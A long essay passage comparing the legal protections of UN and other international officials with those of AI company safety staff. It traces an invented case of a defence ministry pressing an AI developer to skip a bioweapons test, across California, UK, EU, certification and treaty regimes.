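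The Court's advisory opinions are not normally binding, but under the convention both sides must accept an opinion in this kind of dispute as decisive. Cumaraswamy still waited about three and a half years after the interview for the Court's opinion.

Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert, was writing a report for the UN on human rights and young people, but his government would not let him travel to Geneva to present it. On 15 December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the convention protected him. His position changed a week later, when a revolution overthrew the government.

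### An organisation that can bring a claim

In September 1948 members of Lehi, a militant Zionist group, shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat who was mediating in Palestine for the UN. Until then, under international law, generally only a victim's own country could seek compensation from the state responsible. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could do so itself.

In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses when an official was harmed, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the harm to the victim and their family. The majority reasoned from Article 100 of the UN Charter that an official who had to rely on her own government for protection would have a reason to please it, so she must be able to rely on the UN. For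 the same reason, the UN can bring a claim even against the official's own country.

In 1950 Israel paid the UN $54,628 for its losses from Bernadotte's death. But a claim like this brings money only after the harm is done, and the organisation decides whether to make one. The UN also cannot sue a state at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there. It has to negotiate or ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did for Cumaraswamy.

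### The loyalty inquiries of the 1950s

In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury in New York questioned American UN staff about communism. Some refused to answer, citing their right under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution not to incriminate themselves. The United States was paying more than a third of the UN's budget. Trygve Lie, the first secretary-general, asked three outside lawyers for advice, and they told him that American staff who refused to answer were unfit for their posts. He dismissed staff who had refused.

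Under a secret arrangement dating from 1949, the State Department was already telling Lie which Americans it thought were communists. In January 1953 President Truman ordered formal loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to, and Lie let the FBI interview and fingerprint staff inside the UN's headquarters. Hammarskjöld, who succeeded him that spring, later made the agents leave.

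Immunity did little for these employees because it covered only official acts, and the investigators mostly asked about their politics and private associations. Article 100 should have helped them more, but Lie was the person best placed to invoke it.

The dismissed UN staff could take disputes with the organisation to its Administrative Tribunal. In 1953 the tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of them, holding that relying on a constitutional right was not serious misconduct that would have justified dismissal. It ordered the UN to take some of them back, but Secretary-General Hammarskjöld paid them compensation instead, as the tribunal's rules allowed.

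The United States did not want the UN to pay. According to the International Court of Justice, the secretary-general asked the General Assembly for an extra $179,420 to cover the awards, and in December 1953 the Assembly asked the Court whether it could refuse. In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the Court held that it could not, on any grounds. It reasoned that the tribunal was an independent judicial body whose judgments were final, and that the secretary-general had bound the whole organisation when he signed the employment contracts.

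Under this rule, the members who control an organisation's budget must pay for its illegal dismissals even when they wanted the staff dismissed. It is a strong rule, and companies have nothing quite like it. The Assembly did pay, but in 1955 it changed the tribunal's statute so that a committee of governments could send disputed judgments to the Court. That procedure lasted until 1995.

American staff at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, fared somewhat better. Peter Duberg and several colleagues refused to answer to the new US loyalty board, and UNESCO's director-general, himself an American, declined to renew their contracts. In 1955 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff cases from many international bodies, ruled for them. It held that the head of an international organisation must not help carry out one member state's policy in this way. UNESCO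 contested the tribunal's jurisdiction at the International Court of Justice and lost. The loyalty programme continued until 1986, when an American court found that it violated the First Amendment.

### What a staff tribunal can order today

The UN replaced its old tribunal with a two-level system in 2009. A staff member can now ask a judge to suspend a dismissal before it takes effect, while managers review it. The judge will agree if the dismissal looks unlawful, the matter is urgent and the harm would be irreparable. The suspension could keep the staff member in her job for a few important weeks.

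After a dismissal case ends, however, the UN can still pay the employee instead of reinstating them. The judges set the amount, normally no more than two years' salary, by looking at what the employee has lost. For a dismissed director of the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Dispute Tribunal (2022) considered the level of his post, the time left on his contract and his chances of renewal.

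The ILO's tribunal can order reinstatement. Kluwer Patent Blog reports that the tribunal made the European Patent Office restore Ion Brumme, a staff-union leader, to "the position he held immediately before his dismissal" and pay him €30,000 in damages. Such orders are unusual. In one run of 21 judgments from a 2007 session, the tribunal dismissed 14 claims and awarded money in the other seven, according to the *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review* from FICSA, a federation of international civil servants' associations.

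### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects countries to check that they have given up chemical weapons. Its treaty contains nearly the same two-sided promise as Article 100. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997. In 2000 the member states renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005.

In early 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, accusing him of poor financial management and of destroying staff morale. He believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war. *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) of the ILO's Administrative Tribunal describes what followed.

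In March the United States asked the OPCW's executive council to call on Bustani to resign. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and eighteen abstained, well short of the required two-thirds majority. The United States then called a special meeting of all member states, which removed him with immediate effect on 22 April, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the 98 states present voted to remove him, but abstentions did not count. According to Bustani, the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

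The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not hear the case because the member states had made a political decision and Bustani, as director-general, was not an ordinary member of staff. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political, and that judges can review it whoever made it. If member states could remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify removing a director-general, but only after he had been able to defend himself before an impartial body, and Bustani had not been given that chance.

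The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded him his lost pay for the remaining three years and three weeks of his term, minus any money he had received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for the injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for the injury, which he planned to give to the OPCW's aid for developing countries.

How far a staff tribunal should go in reviewing member states' political decisions is debatable. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, a case note, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. Governments need some way to remove a leader they no longer trust, and Bustani's unanimous renewal two years earlier does not prove that he was still doing well. But the tribunal's ruling would still have let them remove him if they had made specific accusations and let someone independent hear his answers.

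The judgment came almost fifteen months after the vote. By then Bustani's successor had been in office for about a year, and Bustani had not asked for his job back. The OPCW had to pay, but the United States faced no consequences, because the tribunal has power over organisations, not their members. The tribunal did not decide whether American pressure had made the vote an abuse of power, because it had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds.

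### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which is separate from the UN, prosecutes people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, protects the independence of its judges and prosecutors, gives them extensive immunity and makes retaliation against them a crime. But the United States has never joined the court, so it has not accepted these obligations. The court also has no police, so it would need a member state to arrest any American official it charged.

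In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people involved in the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The US government objects that the court claims power over citizens of countries that never accepted its authority. The court answers that it may prosecute crimes committed on its members' territory whatever the suspect's nationality, much as a country's own courts can prosecute a foreign visitor.

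By August 2026 the US administration had sanctioned nine of the ICC's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and a senior trial lawyer, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). They and their families cannot enter the United States. The government freezes any property they have there, and people within US jurisdiction may not do business with them or provide them services, as the Asser Institute's interview on the sanctions (2026) explains.

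That last rule has caused most of the harm, because so much of daily life depends on American companies. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*, citing The Times, reports that the Slovenian judge Beti Hohler told the European Parliament that companies had blocked or cancelled her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight. The Georgian judge Gocha Lordkipanidze cannot send money home to pay a relative's carer.

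European banks don't necessarily have to follow American sanctions, but some have closed officials' accounts to avoid being penalized themselves. Realtid's *Stängda konton*, which relays reports from other outlets, adds that sanctions have affected the health insurance of judges who had paid their premiums. The sanctions also stopped Prost from speaking at American universities, including online.

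Psaledakis (2026) reports in *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* that the US government sanctioned judges for issuing an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and for an earlier decision to open a case about American troops in Afghanistan. These rulings were clearly official acts, but immunity from legal process doesn't help a judge whom nobody has sued or charged. The Treasury put the judges on a sanctions list, and banks and technology companies then cut off services to them.

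### The court itself on the list

On 9 October 2026 the Treasury added the court itself to its sanctions list. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Treasury issued four licences at the same time, allowing some dealings to continue. One permits the transactions needed to keep the court running, for a period of 180 days. According to Libnanews' *CPI*, it covers salaries, rent, insurance and member states' contributions, and expires on 7 April 2027. The others cover information technology, pensions and matters concerning the court's detainees.

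CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"* quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as saying the United States designed the action to give member states a chance to "negotiate and present a solution". Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the six months an ultimatum that would in effect let the administration decide whom the court can prosecute. That seems right, at least for the cases Washington cares about. The court's rules forbid its judges to accept instructions, but the United States is instead pressing the governments that pay them and can change the law they apply.

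Those governments are divided. They moved their annual meeting, which runs until 7 December, from New York to The Hague so that sanctioned officials could attend. Diplomats have discussed limiting the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state, according to AP reporting in Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Such an amendment would need approval from two thirds of the member states and then ratification, and the earliest a vote could come is December 2027. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that the governments were unlikely to agree on reforms this week, though they might choose someone to lead talks with Washington. Seven countries have announced in the past year that they will leave the court.

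The court has also taken practical steps that may help its staff more than its statements do. It has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid part of the 2026 salaries in advance. Japan, the largest contributor, paid its annual share early. The hardest problem is finding a bank, and diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle the court's money. Campaigners also want the European Union to use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, though a bank would then have to violate either the statute or the sanctions.

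Three of the judges, including Prost, asked an American court to suspend the sanctions on them. Judge Jesse Furman refused on 23 November. He found that the president had the power to impose the sanctions under emergency law, and described them as departures from American tradition that his court was "not free to second-guess", according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*. The judges can still pursue their claim that Rubio acted arbitrarily in choosing whom to sanction.

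The same day, Furman ruled that the First Amendment protects people who submit evidence to the ICC or argue before it. Truthout's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* reports that the protection covers people throughout the country, not only the two groups that sued. The sanctions on the judges remain in place.

The United States cannot make the same argument about treaties in every case. In July 2025 it also sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN's expert on human rights in the Palestinian territories, who told The Times that she now has to borrow money. She is an "expert on mission" under the UN's immunities convention, which the United States joined in 1970. The UN can argue that the convention entitles experts to whatever immunities they need to work independently, and that they cannot do so without a bank account. The United States can answer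 that the convention does not mention sanctions, and that she went beyond her mission. The UN could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, as it did for Cumaraswamy, but an opinion in her favour would not by itself make a bank reopen her account.

### How AI lab staff compare

A safety lead at an AI company is worse off than a UN official on all four questions that determine how far someone can resist a lawful order, though the gap is much wider on some than on others.

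If a defence ministry asks a UN official to drop a test, the official must refuse, and the ministry breaches Article 100 of the UN Charter by asking, but a safety lead at an AI lab has to obey a manager who has agreed to the ministry's request. A country could copy part of Article 100 in an ordinary statute that forbids its officials to press a company's safety staff except through a formal published order. Pressure from parent companies would be harder to restrict, because Article 100 bars instructions from authorities "external to the Organization", whereas company law treats a company as existing for its owner's benefit.

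The safety lead also has no immunity. If she had a UN official's protection, prosecutors could not charge her under export law for sharing test transcripts as part of her job, unless her employer waived the immunity. But immunity would not have helped the British biologist whose company closed her account because of a letter from the Commerce Department, since the department, like the Treasury when it sanctioned the judges, did not need a court. The UN's exemption from immigration rules also lasts only as long as the job, so a foreign official who loses her post in New York may have to leave the country.

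The gap is narrower on job security. The UN must have a proper ground for dismissing someone, whereas an at-will employee in California who challenges a dismissal must show that it violated a statute or public policy. British and French employees have protection closer to that of UN staff. Nearly everywhere, though, the usual remedy is still compensation after the dismissal.

The widest gap is in who defends the staff member. The UN can bring a claim for an injured official against any government, including the official's own. An AI company may fight the government over its own contracts, as Anthropic has, but once the company gives in, nobody has a duty to take up the safety lead's case. Lie and the OPCW's members also gave in when the government pressing them was a major funder. Anyone designing the international AI developer that some people have proposed would therefore need to examine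 its budget as closely as its charter, and keep any one government from paying a third of that budget.

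## One instruction traced through every regime

In this invented case, a defence ministry writes to an AI developer at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, asking for the developer's newest model within 72 hours. The ministry wants the model on its own network and on the developer's public service, which ministry contractors use. The developer's published framework requires a bioweapons test before any release, and the test needs nine more days. The letter cites no power to compel, but the ministry is an important customer, and the developer's parent company agrees to the request the same morning.

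Three members of the testing team object. The safety lead refuses to approve the release. A test engineer reports it to the authorities. A biologist from abroad, who judges whether the model's answers would help an attacker, agrees with both and could take either course. For the national laws, we assume all three work in the country whose ministry sent the letter.

### The safety lead refuses

In California she has a good case, because SB 53 forbids the company to break its framework and the Labor Code protects people who refuse to help break a statute. But her claim could fail on the details of the deal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The company might therefore argue that the delivery to the ministry is an evaluation, though it could hardly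 say that of the public service.

SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts applies only if the company that trained the model is a party to the contract. If the parent signs a contract for Thursday delivery but a subsidiary trained the model, the exception may not apply. The company's lawyers would presumably notice this and have the subsidiary sign.

In London, no statute requires the test, so the order is probably lawful. A tribunal would ask whether it was reasonable to dismiss her for disobeying it. In Paris, she could argue that the AI Act made the order unlawful, but she would have to rely on French employment law, since the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers only reporting. Grassley's federal bill would protect her for reporting her reasons, but not for refusing.

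Giving her a post like a Boeing certifier's would change more, because the company could not lawfully release the model on Thursday without her signature. Under the other regimes, it can replace her and release the model anyway.

An international official would have to ignore the ministry's letter. If her director-general gave in to it, the letter would at least help her prove that he was acting on a government's instructions.

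### The test engineer reports

The engineer's job is to assess catastrophic risk, so SB 53 protects him if he reports the missing test to California's attorney general. But the act lets the attorney general pass employees' reports to the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, so his report could reach the department that set the deadline. The act exempts the report from public-records requests but does not say whether the attorney general must remove his name before sharing it.

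A colleague outside the safety team would have to rely on the Labor Code's general whistleblower section. According to FindLaw's text, that section does not stop an employer from acting against someone who reveals trade secrets, so she should report that the test is unfinished and leave out the transcripts. The section also forbids the company to punish an employee because a relative made a protected report.

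In Britain the engineer would have to show a likely danger, which an unfinished test seldom does. He is best placed in the EU, where he can report a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, and his employer would then have to justify any punishment. Grassley's bill would let him report a serious danger to any member of Congress. A certifier could go to the regulator, and the UN's internal rules prohibit retaliation against staff who report misconduct.

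Neither the AI Office nor his company's internal channel is likely to answer him by Thursday. Even the UN's tribunal has five working days to consider a request to suspend a dismissal.

### The biologist from abroad

Most of these laws apply to the biologist on the same terms as to her colleagues, but losing her job would harm her more. Britain, like the United States, usually gives sponsored workers about 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave. Holders of an EU Blue Card, a permit for skilled workers, generally get at least three months.

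The ministry might also insist that only citizens work on its version of the model, which would exclude her as Lutnick's letter excluded Anthropic's foreign staff. Export law could limit what she sent to her own government. She might not be eligible for a statutory certification post, since governments often reserve sensitive jobs for citizens. In an international organisation, her nationality would be unremarkable and her job would exempt her from immigration restrictions.

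### The four questions by regime

The table lists, for each regime, the answers to the four questions about how far someone can resist a lawful order. No AI company has the post described in the certification row, which is modelled on Boeing's certifiers.

| Regime | Free from outside instructions? | Immune from legal process? | Secure, with a tribunal? | Who defends her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | If she reports or refuses a breach of law | Her own lawyer |
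| United Kingdom | No | No | Tribunal reviews dismissal, usually awards money | A union, if she has one |
| European Union | No | From some claims over a report | Strong for reports; otherwise varies by country | Her own lawyer, with some state help |
| Proposed US federal law | No | No | For reports only | Labor Department, at first |
| Certification post | From managers' interference only | No | For reports; pay and layoffs exposed | The regulator, if willing |
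| International organisation | Yes | For official acts | Yes, but it may pay instead of reinstating | The organisation, if willing |

As the first column shows, only the international organisation's rules bind the government that wants to influence the employee, so a certification post would not be enough on its own.

The EU's partial immunity covers trade secrets but not state secrets. The Directive also requires member states to offer whistleblowers free advice, and legal aid in criminal and some cross-border civil cases. This help is useful, but it doesn't give whistleblowers the backing of an institution that has its own reasons to fight the ministry.

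### If the ministry classifies the order

Secrecy hurts the engineer more than the safety lead, because he has to disclose information while she only has to decline. The British, EU and proposed federal rules generally do not protect him if he gives classified evidence to someone without clearance. In California he could look for a federal official with clearance, but the state attorney general's staff may not have it.

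SB 53 also lets a company redact its published documents to protect national security, so its public summary of the model's tests could omit the reason it stopped a test early. The company must describe what it removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The safety lead loses her advantage if the company fires her, because she would have to explain in court what she refused to do. The government could try to keep the letter out of evidence. A certifier with statutory power to block the release would need a court less, unless the statute exempted military work.

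### If the company rewrites its framework first

If the order is public but the company follows its amendment procedure and deletes the test on Tuesday, the safety lead probably loses her right to refuse in California, though New York's law might still protect her. The engineer can report only a danger, not a violation.

The amendment matters less under other regimes. The AI Act still requires the company to assess the model's risks, Grassley's bill does not depend on the framework, and the framework had no legal force in Britain. A certifier would be safe only if her regulator, rather than the company, decided which tests she had to certify.

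The company would have until Thursday 1 April to publish the change and a justification. Calling the change routine would be unwise if the ministry's deadline was the real reason, because SB 53 bans misleading statements. The public might then learn about the letter four weeks after the release. If the order was classified too, the company could redact that part of the justification. The three Californians would then have little more than the right to report a danger, and they might be unable to describe that danger without revealing a secret.

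### A safety officer, or a right to refuse

The most direct remedy would be a statutory safety officer whose signature was required, like a Boeing certifier's, and who was free from instructions, like a data protection officer. The ministry would then have to convince her or the regulator, or get the law changed, which it could hardly do in 72 hours. But legislators might exempt military customers such as the ministry. A single officer would also be an obvious target for pressure.

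DeepMind's union organisers want a right of refusal that employers could grant without new legislation. A modest version might let staff refuse to certify a test they know is unfinished. The safety lead could rely on it even if the order was lawful. But the employer has to agree to the term, and Google has not. Most American AI staff have no recognised union to negotiate such a term.

### Treaties that protect people who report their own state

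Neither remedy helps the engineer if his own government treats his report as a crime. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, served 18 years in prison after telling a British newspaper in 1986 about his country's nuclear weapons.

Disarmament campaigners have worked on this problem for decades. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023) credits a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard with the idea that citizens should help monitor nuclear treaties. In the late 1950s the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revision of the UN Charter that required anyone who knew of a disarmament violation to tell UN inspectors. The draft also forbade countries to punish informants and provided for asylum for them and their families. Szilard later suggested that the accused government pay a tax-free reward of $1 million, which it would get back if the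 report proved wrong.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, revived the idea after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993), he argued that inspectors and satellites alone could not make a ban on nuclear weapons safe. Detecting 90% to 95% of violations may be enough for other weapons, but a state that hid a few nuclear bombs could blackmail a disarmed world. He wanted the treaty to make reporting violations by one's own state a legal right and a civic duty, and to require every member to write both into national law.

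His evidence that people would do it was a 1958 poll in six countries. In each country, at least half of respondents said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69% of everyone else. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the samples and people risk nothing by telling a pollster they would inform on their government.

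Rotblat took the charge of disloyalty seriously. He thought that national law could remove much of the stigma, and that people also needed to extend their loyalty beyond their country to mankind. To deter hoaxes, he suggested ignoring anonymous reports and punishing deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports would be a bad rule for the test engineer, who may dare to report only anonymously. Rotblat's answer about dictatorships is less convincing. He expected international monitoring offices inside such countries to make reporting easier, but the secret police could watch who went in.

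A model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which the United Nations circulated to its members, puts much of this into legal language. People would have to report violations to an international agency, and this duty would override national-security laws and employment contracts. No state could arrest or prosecute someone for reporting in good faith, and other member states would have to give that person asylum if she were in danger. If a national authority ruled against someone because of her report, she could appeal to the agency, whose decision would be final. The draft also protects employees who have "opposed any practice" they suspected was a violation, which might cover the safety lead's refusal as well as the engineer's report.

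When countries negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, they considered a "Rotblat clause" to protect citizens who informed on their governments. They did not agree to it, even though they were willing to ban nuclear weapons outright.

Recent proposals for AI treaties have returned to the idea. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would commit its members to protect people who report unlawful or dangerous AI development, but its short clause leaves the details to the members. The fullest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. The agreement lists criminal charges, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement among the forms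 of retaliation that members must prevent. Members would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe-conduct travel documents. A state that mistreated a whistleblower would be violating the agreement, and an executive council could call for sanctions.

The biologist needs the draft's ban on cancelling visas, but the draft might not apply to her case. It covers violations of the agreement and other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Skipping a bioweapons test might be neither, even if the model could help someone kill thousands of people. A treaty meant to protect staff in her position would also have to cover breaches of safety-testing requirements.

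Asylum has precedents. A 1949 American law allowed up to a hundred defectors a year, plus their immediate families, to settle in the United States, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that refugee law may need to change before AI whistleblowers qualify, and that paying them might look like paying citizens to defect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes with asylum guarantees as highly feasible within a year. That rating seems right for a secure reporting channel, but optimistic for guaranteeing asylum to someone a rival power calls a traitor.

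Governments might accept a narrower arrangement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states agree beforehand on what an informant may disclose. The informant could describe a possible violation and give inspectors leads, but could not send them the company's models, data or code. This would protect the engineer when he sends his simplest message, that the test has nine days left, without requiring his government to let its most valuable technology leave the country.

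Any such treaty is some way off. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want US-China talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development (*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs article).

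### An AI developer staffed by international officials

A more ambitious proposal is to stop any single country from controlling the developer. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone would be allowed to build the most advanced AI. The campaigner Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition named after the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control.

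The model Nuclear Weapons Convention shows what the staff rules of such a developer might look like. It follows the UN's rules on instructions, outside influence and immunity. The agency's director-general serves a four-year term and can serve only one more. A member that falls two years behind on its contributions normally loses its vote, which helps counter the kind of financial threat that José Bustani described at the chemical weapons organisation. But a country that paid a third of the budget could do serious damage long before then.

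In the invented case, the ministry would break the treaty by sending its letter, and the director-general would have to reject the letter. The safety lead would no longer need to resist alone. The biologist would benefit too, but only if her country had joined, because the convention allows only citizens of member states to work for the agency.

The developer's data centres would still have to be in some country, and that country's government could cut off their power or send in the police. The rules would also protect staff from any one government but not from all of them together. If the members jointly voted to drop the bioweapons test, the staff would have to accept the decision.

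An international agency that oversees AI companies has more support than one that builds models. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency. Such an agency could give its inspectors the protections of international officials, but the company staff whose work they inspected would remain ordinary employees.

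### Should employees be able to obstruct an elected government?

All these protections would help unelected staff obstruct an elected government. Suppose the ministry wants the model because hackers are shutting down hospitals and no other system can find how they got in. A nine-day delay could kill people. The safety lead has seen the test results but not the intelligence, so she cannot compare the two risks. If she judges wrongly, voters cannot dismiss her. Soldiers may not choose which lawful orders to obey, and it is hard to see why a defence supplier's staff should have more say over the country's defence than soldiers do. The right to refuse could also work against safety. If a government ordered a dangerous model withdrawn, an engineer who thinks safety rules are crippling his country could claim the same right.

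The objection is stronger because so few people are involved. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI development. They cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If most of these people refused together, the government might be unable to replace them.

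Refusing to take part is still different from a veto. Signing a release takes no rare skill, so the ministry can have its model as soon as someone else signs. The safety lead is asking only to keep her job. A few irreplaceable researchers could block a project by refusing, but they can already do that by resigning together. With protection they would lose less by refusing, which matters, but they would gain no new power.

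Legislators could also limit the protection to published rules. If a statute requires the test, the safety lead is carrying out an elected legislature's decision, which the ministry wants to ignore. Rotblat made a similar argument about treaties, writing that a law protecting informants would merely underwrite an agreement the government had already made on its citizens' behalf. This reply is much weaker if the company wrote the rule itself, because voters had no say in it. A right to refuse any work an employee finds immoral is harder still to defend on this ground.

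Prompt review would deal with real emergencies. A law could let a named minister override the safety officer within the 72 hours, provided the minister did so in writing and sent the reasons to the regulator and a legislative committee, in secret if necessary. Deadlines this short are at least conceivable, since the draft by Scher and colleagues gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint from another member, and 24 hours to open a suspected site once the council has called for an inspection.

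The democratic objection has little force against the engineer, whose report doesn't block anything and may give elected legislators facts they need. It has the most force against a statutory safety officer, because she could stop a release. Any law that creates her post should therefore include the override. The minister could still have the model on Thursday morning, but he would have to put his name to the decision to skip the last nine days of testing.
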